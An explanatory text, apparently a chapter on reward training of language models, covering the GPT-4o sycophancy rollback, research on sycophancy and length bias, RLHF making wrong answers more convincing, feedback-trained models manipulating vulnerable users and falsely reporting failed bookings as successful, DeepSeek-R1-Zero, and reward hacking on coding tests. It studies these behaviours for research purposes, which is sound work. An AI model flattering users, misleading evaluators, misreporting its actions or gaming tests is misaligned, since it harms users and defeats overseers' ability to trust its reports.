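Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the old reward scores an honest reply about the cafe 1 point above a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the gap by 0.6 points towards flattery. The honest reply still leads by 0.4 points after either change alone, but trails by 0.2 after both. If the two replies start out equally likely and beta is 0.1, the best policy gives the honest reply 98% of the time after one change and 12% of the time after both.

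Adding a new signal can also weaken an old one whose weight stays the same, because many training programs divide rewards or advantages by their standard deviation. If the old reward and an unrelated new signal each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.41, and dividing by it leaves the old reward with 71% of its former influence. It is not known whether this happened to GPT-4o.

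OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. Its first, shorter statement had given a simpler explanation, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who examined the update reached much the same conclusion. None of these accounts describes the direct test, which would be to repeat the training without the thumbs signal and keep everything else the same.

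The signal added in April can't explain the flattery that users were already getting in March. The version the company restored dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors.

### A test that measured the same approval

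Before release, OpenAI tested the update with offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version. The results of both generally looked good. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although models were supposed to avoid it under OpenAI's own rules and the company was researching related problems.

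Some of the expert testers who try each new model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the quantitative results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version.

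The A/B test couldn't show whether users were right to like a reply, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. In such tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, users' choices between two replies, and usage. A model trained to get thumbs-ups should do well on all of these if the training works. The test could have revealed a reward that didn't match users' tastes, but users apparently did like the replies.

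Choosing a model by A/B test also adds selection pressure. It is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, and here the proxy reward was user approval. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI narrowed many candidates to a handful and tested those on users. The version that employees called HH stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back the next day.

It is less clear why the wider public reacted so differently. The complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who may not be typical. People may also enjoy flattery at first but find it grating after several replies, which would fit OpenAI's remark that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

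### Longer answers

Controlled experiments had already shown that training on approval rewards several traits besides quality, of which length is the easiest to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three kinds of preference data: people's judgments of long answers (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and comparisons generated by a language model (RLCD). They sorted replies into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. They also trained policies on a reward that depended only on how close a reply came to a target length.

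| Data | Average tokens, SFT | Average tokens, PPO | Reward gain not due to length | PPO's win rate against SFT | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On the WebGPT dataset, nearly all the gain in reward came from longer responses. A rule that did not depend on their content did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets.

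The judges in these comparisons were language models, which may themselves favour long replies, but that doesn't fully explain the length-trained policy's wins. Choosing the longest of eight SFT replies won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those replies were longer than the length-trained policy's. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the policy more descriptive, because padding replies with repetition would have moved it further from the SFT model. Without the penalty, the policy's win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

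The bias toward longer replies was hard to remove. Balancing the WebGPT data so that longer and shorter replies won equally often cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so the model had apparently learned little besides length. Length seems to have mattered less for the 2020 summarisers.

### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for sycophancy in human preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model using those features predicted people's choices correctly 71% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

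Matching the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted which reply people preferred. People also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

Optimisation can magnify a six-point advantage. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reply that wins 56% of the time scores 0.24 higher than its rival. With InstructGPT's beta of 0.02, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of giving that reply over an otherwise equal one by e¹², or roughly 170,000. Real training stops far short of that optimum, and replies usually differ in other ways too.

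Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a convincing reply that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still won 45% of the time. This was a demanding test, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096. Two kinds of sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning against this reward model, while best-of-n sampling with it reduced two kinds.

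In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how optimizing a reward can make a model agree with false beliefs more or less often. For a prompt that contains a false belief, the best policy agrees more often than the reference model exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is larger over the reference model's agreeing replies than over its correcting replies.

The exponential gives extra weight to rare high scores. Suppose half of the reference model's replies correct the user, and all of these score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 90% of them score 0 while 10% are charming enough to score 3. Agreeing replies score lower on average, at 0.3. Mild optimisation, with beta at 2, makes the model more honest by reducing the share of agreeing replies from 50% to 45%. Stronger optimisation makes it more sycophantic, raising the share to 52% with beta at 1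 and 85% with beta at 0.5.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. On 30% to 40% of prompts, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that corrected the user. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

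They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because someone who holds a false belief is likely to reward a reply that agrees with it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let users rate replies to their own prompts. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the crowd workers who judged replies about misconceptions were not the people who held those misconceptions.

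### Preferences or demonstrations?

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that the preference for agreement is real but uneven, and that it isn't the only source of sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreement is often appropriate, since many users are right. They graded how agreeable the replies were in three human preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on replies to their own prompts, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects preferences from people in five countries to study differences in values.

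For invalid moral or personal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the reply that agreed less. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate replies to their own prompts, although the two datasets also differ in users, topics and instructions.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training to see when sycophancy appears. Two of the tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected and how often it sided with an opinion the user had stated. The third measured excessive validation and similar habits in personal advice. The final OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models had also trained on automatically checked answers.

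| Test | Model | Pretrained | SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
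| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already there after SFT. The largest later increase was OLMo 3's rise from 81.8 to 93.5, which came after preference training had finished.

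These results count against the common view that human preferences are the main cause. They are weaker evidence about the GPT-4o update, because all three models used DPO or a similar method, with no live ratings from users. Demonstrations can also reflect human preferences. OpenAI says existing models write some of its demonstrations, and if those models learned from human approval, SFT can pass on what they learned.

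### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied a failure that is harder for an outsider to see than flattery, in which training makes wrong answers more convincing. The researchers used PPO to train a language model to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The reward model had learned from people's evaluations of such arguments. People then had three minutes to decide which option was correct.

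Approval rose by 6 percentage points while accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted the wrong answer 41% of the time before and 65% after. Their overall error rate in judging answers rose from 43% to 58.5%, above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. A general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena had a similar effect. The trained policies selected or invented evidence for their answers, and their false arguments became more consistent.

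A second experiment used programming problems. The model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the human judges checked code. The judges had ten minutes per program, and they accepted incorrect programs 18 percentage points more often after the model was trained.

The short time limits probably increased the effect, and the models had only about 7 billion parameters. Still, nobody had instructed the models to deceive, and users usually spend far less than three minutes deciding whether to click a thumbs-up button.

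### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results look good. It added sycophancy evaluations to its release process, planned early tests with volunteers, and said it would give more weight to hand testing. It also said it would change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

OpenAI also graded replies for sycophancy when training GPT-5, released in August 2025, and used the grades as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with GPT-4o.

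The offline improvement means somewhat less if the evaluation used the same kind of grader as the training, which the system card doesn't rule out. The tests on real traffic at least used conversations that nobody had selected to provoke flattery. In October 2025 OpenAI added evaluations of users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, in an update developed with more than 170 mental health experts.

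Other developers have also made progress in reducing sycophancy, with some sign of overcorrection. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

A model's memory of its user can still make it too agreeable. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points across 14 models. This happened without any training, so a better reward during development may not be enough if the finished product then gives the model information about its user's beliefs.

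### Wrong weights or the wrong signal?

According to OpenAI, the reward had been working until several changes upset its balance. If so, the remedy is to restore the balance and test for sycophancy. Fortune (2025) reported that outside experts saw no easy fix and thought that solving the problem fully would take more substantial changes to training. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two replies can't separate "better" from "more agreeable".

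The strong version of that argument doesn't fit the Community Alignment data, where people showed almost no overall preference for agreement and sometimes penalised it. How much feedback favours agreement evidently depends a great deal on who gives it and what they think they are judging.

GPT-5 better supports the idea that weights can fix the problem, but its reward included information missing from approval. A sycophancy grader has to judge whether a reply agrees too much. The correction that Shapira and colleagues derive also needs a judgement missing from approval, because it subtracts a penalty whenever a reply endorses a false belief. In the example with the charming replies, a penalty of 0.86 at a beta of 0.5 would return agreement to its original 50%. Applying the penalty requires a program that reliably recognises when a reply endorses a false belief, and a policy trained against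 that program may learn to exploit its mistakes.

The weights therefore matter only when another signal measures what approval misses. OpenAI could build such a signal for flattery, since a third party can usually recognise it. Persuasive wrong answers are harder to detect. Wen and colleagues' judges were trying to be accurate and received bonuses for correct judgments, and collecting more hurried judgments of the same kind would reproduce the same errors.

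Average scores can also hide serious harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful things they wanted to do, and only 2% of them rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

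Mixing in safety training, even as 75% of the data, did little to prevent this. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better but could lead to other harmful behavior. In another setting, a booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With a filter that caught such lies, it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Language models simulated the users, so the experiment shows that such a reward can produce these behaviors but doesn't measure how often training on real users' feedback would.

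User approval also still influences models through decisions made outside training. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a list of goals that included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

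## DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025: rewards for correct answers without demonstrations

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply, but people sometimes like wrong answers. For some tasks, a program can check the answer instead. If the correct answer to a math problem is 12, a few lines of code can compare the model's final answer with 12, no matter how charming or long the rest of the reply is. Researchers call this a checkable or verifiable reward.

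DeepSeek used rewards for correct answers to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without SFT. Fine-tuning included no demonstrations of how to solve problems, so the experiment is an unusually clear test of whether a reward can take a model beyond imitation.

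### Two rules instead of a reward model

The pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The researchers put every question into a short template with instructions to write the reasoning first and the answer second, each between its own pair of markers, but no advice on how to reason. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts. One was for a correct result, which a program checked by comparing the final answer with a reference or by running code on test cases. The other was for putting the reasoning between the right markers.

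Training used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. At each step the policy generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The KL penalty was weak, with a beta of 0.001, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy. The penalty therefore slowed the policy's drift from the starting model but didn't limit how far it could eventually move. The run took 512 GPUs a little over eight days, which would cost about $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, not including pretraining.

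Guo and colleagues avoided a learned reward model because they had found that policies exploit such models in long training runs. Retraining the reward model to counter this would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process. They saw the same exploitation when they trained the successor, DeepSeek-R1, with a reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the policy got worse at programming problems from the competition site Codeforces.

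With rule-based rewards, however, a model can only practise tasks that rules can score. The researchers left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because a program could not easily check them, and no simple rule can score an essay. Rules can also have loopholes, as later training on code showed.

### From 15.6% to 77.9%

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Accuracy on the hardest of the five levels in MATH, another collection of problems, rose from about 55% to 90%.

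Memorised answers are unlikely to explain much of this. The pretraining data ran until July 2024, after the 2024 AIME, and the researchers' filter could miss reworded copies of test problems. But the model also scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad, which was held after the pretraining data ended.

The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not take length into account. The model used the extra tokens to check its steps and try other approaches. Partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, for example, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and started again. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" appeared five to seven times as often at the end of training as at the start.

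Some of this increase may be due to longer answers, which contain more of most words. The sudden changes late in training were partly caused by a higher limit on answer length. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the limit to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. The word "wait", previously rare, became common around the same time.

### What the pretrained model had already seen

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was fine-tuned without demonstrations, but its pretraining was a form of imitation. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had learned from a great deal of mathematics and code, including many examples of step-by-step reasoning. Guo and colleagues say these examples enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then identify and strengthen the good ones. They also noticed that some web pages in the pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's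 models, though DeepSeek had not added any deliberately.

The starting score fits that account, because a model that already solves 15.6% of AIME problems at the first attempt gets plenty of rewards to learn from. The experiment therefore shows that developers can get strong reasoning without writing demonstrations of it for fine-tuning, but not how much of the reasoning was new.

### Why demonstrations came back for R1

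DeepSeek-R1-Zero's replies were hard to read. The model mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning, and what it wrote after the reasoning was often just the bare answer. It had practised only problems with checkable answers, so it was also weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages that alternated between demonstrations and rewards. The table gives scores for AIME 2024, for IF-Eval, which tests whether a reply follows instructions about its format, and for AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges general replies:

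| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1, stage 1 | SFT on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, stage 3 | SFT on about 800,000 replies | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and reward models | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

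The researchers made the first demonstrations from solutions sampled from R1-Zero. They kept those that were correct and readable, then had another DeepSeek model rewrite them in a more natural style and people check the results. In the second stage, they added a reward for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward stopped the mixing of languages and made little difference to mathematics, but slightly lowered scores on code. The researchers used learned reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them risked reward hacking.

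The third row of R1's training also shows that imitation could pass on what a model had learned from rewards. Both SFT stages started from the pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. In the second, it was trained to imitate 800,000 replies, about 600,000 of them correct solutions written by the stage 2 model, and it reached the same AIME score as R1-Zero had with rewards alone.

### Rarely right and never right

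Accuracy on one attempt cannot show whether training gave a model a new ability or made an old one more reliable. Researchers therefore also measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@256 of 99.4%. To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k would include a correct one:

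pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With one correct answer out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its pass@1 averages 16% over the two problems, and its pass@256 averages nearly 100%. If training changes the two rates to 90% and zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

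A high pass@k is useful only if something can recognise the correct answer among the k attempts. Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct one about 23% of the time.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models from several families before and after training with checkable rewards, using mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts before this training than after it.

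Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to AIME problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The untrained model had solved seven of these problems, and in five of the six clear cases, at least one solution was soundly reasoned. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance.

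They conclude that training mostly helps the model reliably solve problems it could already solve occasionally. The untrained model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that the trained model could. It also gave the trained model's solutions a relatively high probability, though this was tested on only two problems. Six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results, so the choice of algorithm isn't the obvious cause.

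Distillation, which is SFT on the solutions of a stronger model, did improve results at every k. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions outperformed its base model throughout. Imitation widened the range of problems the model could solve because the demonstrations came from a more capable model.

It is unclear how far the result applies to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The base models in the main experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues report R1-Zero's results for single attempts and majority votes but no comparison at large k. The order of training may matter too. In *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Qu reports that a 2026 study by Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model could improve pass@k even at large k, while SFT followed by reinforcement learning mostly concentrated the model's answers.

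The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so in a trivial sense every solution is already in its distribution. Yue and colleagues accept this, and base their argument on the fact that models without the reinforcement learning succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. If training makes a one-in-a-billion solution common, it seems wrong for any practical purpose to say that it only made an old ability more reliable.

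### A few decisions

Two studies from 2026 examined what changes inside a model or in its answers. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often name. They trained one autoencoder on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and all its later versions so they could follow the same features throughout training.

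Only about ten features changed much. The ones that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic symbols, breaks between steps and the marks that set off formulas. When the researchers added these features to the untrained model by hand, the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the 17.5% that training had achieved. The share of correct answers regardless of format changed little. Much of the early improvement therefore came from the model learning to give its answer in the format the checker required.

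Du and colleagues then took 29 primary-school word problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because "wrong before training" meant only that the model's most likely answer was wrong. A randomly sampled answer was already correct 23.5% of the time.

After 2,000 more training steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% with correct answers counted in any format, so formatting cannot explain the gain. The test with 64 attempts used a different model, so it doesn't show whether this model could have solved the extra problems with more tries before the extra training.

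Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, asked which of a model's choices account for the improvement. Training with GRPO had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the untrained model write the answers, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, they inserted the trained model's choice. They did the same with other interventions:

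| How the model wrote its answers | Accuracy on one attempt | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Untrained model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Untrained model, using its own top choice wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% | 51% |
| Untrained model, using the trained model's top choice there | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens. These almost always included its usual first word, "Alright". That word alone recovers a third of the gain, which suggests that the untrained model could already reason better than it normally did. A token can also affect text written long after it. With the trained model's tokens, answers were nearly twice as long as those the untrained model wrote alone, even though the untrained model still wrote the other 96%.

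These results count against the simplest version of the view that training only concentrates existing probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tested it by sampling whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability, which strongly favours the likely ones. This helped on easier problems but gave no consistent improvement on AIME. It also made the model more likely to repeat itself or stop without an answer, so a better sampling method might help more. Still, the trained model's choices worked better than the ones the untrained model rated most likely at the same points. The untrained model could produce nearly all of a good solution, but it often made the wrong choice at those points.

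### The cost of concentration

Reward training makes answers more alike. In the same study, 16 answers from the untrained model began in 15.6 different ways on average, compared with 3.2 for the trained model.

The policy gradient tends to cause this even when several answers are equally good. Return to the question of why the sky is blue, with probabilities of 0.7 for the wrong reply A, 0.2 for the thin reply B and 0.1 for the good reply C. Suppose a checker gives both true replies a reward of 1. The expected reward is 0.3. If the network had one adjustable number for each reply, the average push on that number would be

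(probability of the reply) × (its reward − expected reward)

This gives −0.21 for A, +0.14 for B and +0.07 for C. Both true replies gain, but B gains twice as much because the policy samples it twice as often. These plain gradient steps therefore keep increasing the ratio of B to C, whereas the ideal solution described earlier leaves it unchanged.

Something similar seems to happen across problems. In one run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Verma's small experiments had shown the same tradeoff. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more varied, recovered only part of the loss. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 similar but made pass@128 much lower. Sampling more answers per question during training helped slightly.

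Better accuracy may not require this loss of variety. When Zhang and colleagues gave each method 256 attempts, the untrained model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the fully trained model. On a single attempt, it was almost as accurate as the fully trained model. The method isn't a practical replacement because it has to run both models for every token, but it shows that a model can get most of the benefit of training and still give more varied answers.

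### When every attempt fails

A model can learn from its own answers only if some of them earn a reward. GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers that all fail. PPO's critic doesn't solve the problem, because it learns to predict a reward of zero, which leaves no difference between the predicted and actual rewards to learn from. Even a method that made the failed answers less likely would not identify which of the many other possible answers was right.

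Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often a group of G answers contains both successes and failures, and so provides a signal:

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With 16 answers per group, a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts gives a training signal in only about one group in 600. A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still be able to solve it, since a success rate as high as 1.2% would produce such a run 5% of the time.

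Qu tested this limit with a toy task. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another adds 3 to the first digit. Starting from 12345, the two in turn give 23451 and then 53451. Qu taught three small models to perform each operation almost perfectly, then used GRPO to train them on problems that combined two to four operations. Some versions had first seen 100 worked examples of combinations:

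| Model | Worked examples | pass@1 before → after GRPO | pass@64 before → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% → 31.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% → 97.9% | 63.3% → 99.1% |

Two of the models had all the skills they needed but learned nothing, because they never combined those skills successfully. The Gemma model did just as badly on the test problems, but it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was enough for it to start learning. After only 100 demonstrations, all three models improved a great deal.

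Pass@64 rose along with pass@1, so in this task reinforcement learning did extend what the models could solve within a fixed number of attempts. The models' component skills were a poor guide to these gains. Some models that had never practised the second operation alone, and failed it when tested, still improved after 300 worked examples of combinations. Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that measuring component skills predicts anything that sampling full solutions doesn't.

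Cai and colleagues applied the same idea to real mathematics with a curriculum, which changes the training problems as the model improves. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers to every training problem to find the limit of the model's ability. They fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions from a stronger model to problems near that limit, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models and three tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a model had failed a test problem 256 times, 226 became solvable, while 38 problems that had been solvable no longer were.

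The curriculum included demonstrations, so these gains don't show what rewards can do alone. There is also no comparison with a model given the same demonstrations but no reinforcement learning. The starting scores are suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B got 20.3% on the MATH500 test before training, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base, which should be the weaker model. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B solved 12.2% of problems within 256 attempts, fewer than random guessing would. Many of its answers were probably cut off or in a form the checker couldn't read. If so, some of the apparent new ability was the model learning to finish and format its answers.

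### Counterexamples and new theorems

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest direct contrast between copying and reward, though on a narrower task, in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They removed one condition at a time from true theorems to make false statements. For example, "every prime number greater than 2 is odd" becomes false without "greater than 2", because 2 is a counterexample. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model first to copy counterexamples and then, with GRPO, to produce ones that passed a program's check.

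| | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a counterexample at the first attempt | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Finds one within eight attempts | 49% | 64% | 67% |
| Recognises a true theorem as true | 27% | 0% | 65% |

Every demonstration contained a counterexample, so the model learned to offer one even when the theorem was true. Reinforcement learning fixed this, even though all its training problems were also false statements. However, a version that gave partial credit for counterexamples meeting some of the conditions recognised only 34% of true theorems, though it was just as good at finding counterexamples. Partial credit rewards the model for offering something plausible when no counterexample exists.

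The results on the main task fit Yue and colleagues' account. Demonstrations accounted for most of the rise in success within eight attempts, and training with the reward then made the first attempt more reliable. The comparison isn't quite even, because GRPO started from the SFT model and used 3,506 problems, while SFT used 1,000.

New theorems proved by systems trained with rewards can settle only part of the dispute. A proof that no person had found cannot be a copy of a demonstration, though it may combine published methods. To credit reinforcement learning with the ability, researchers would have to give the same system without that training as many attempts at the same problem. This comparison matters most when the trained system needed many attempts, because base models have tended to catch up when given many attempts.

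## Reward hacking in training on code and graded tasks

A program that checks whether a model's final answer is 12 is hard to cheat. Computer code is harder to check. Developers usually run the model's program on a set of tests and reward the model if they all pass, but a model that can edit files or influence how the tests run may be able to make them pass without solving the problem. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend.

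In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models which had learned to cheat in the company's coding exercises also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly because they don't have Claude's parameters or the details of its training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) therefore rebuilt it with open models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They reported more mixed results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

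### An exact check of part of the goal

Over-optimisation exploits errors in a learned reward model. A test suite doesn't have these errors, because it correctly records which tests passed. But developers want a working program, and they reward only passing the tests. A program that solves the task and one that cheats to pass the tests both get full reward, so the reward curve looks the same whichever the policy is learning to write.

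Cheating can also seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a model starts out using a cheat in one reply in 1,000, and training doubles the odds of that cheat every ten steps. The cheat will appear in 3% of replies after 50 steps, 51% after 100 and 97% after 150. Cheats also have an advantage over honest solutions, because the same trick often works on every problem, while each problem needs its own solution.

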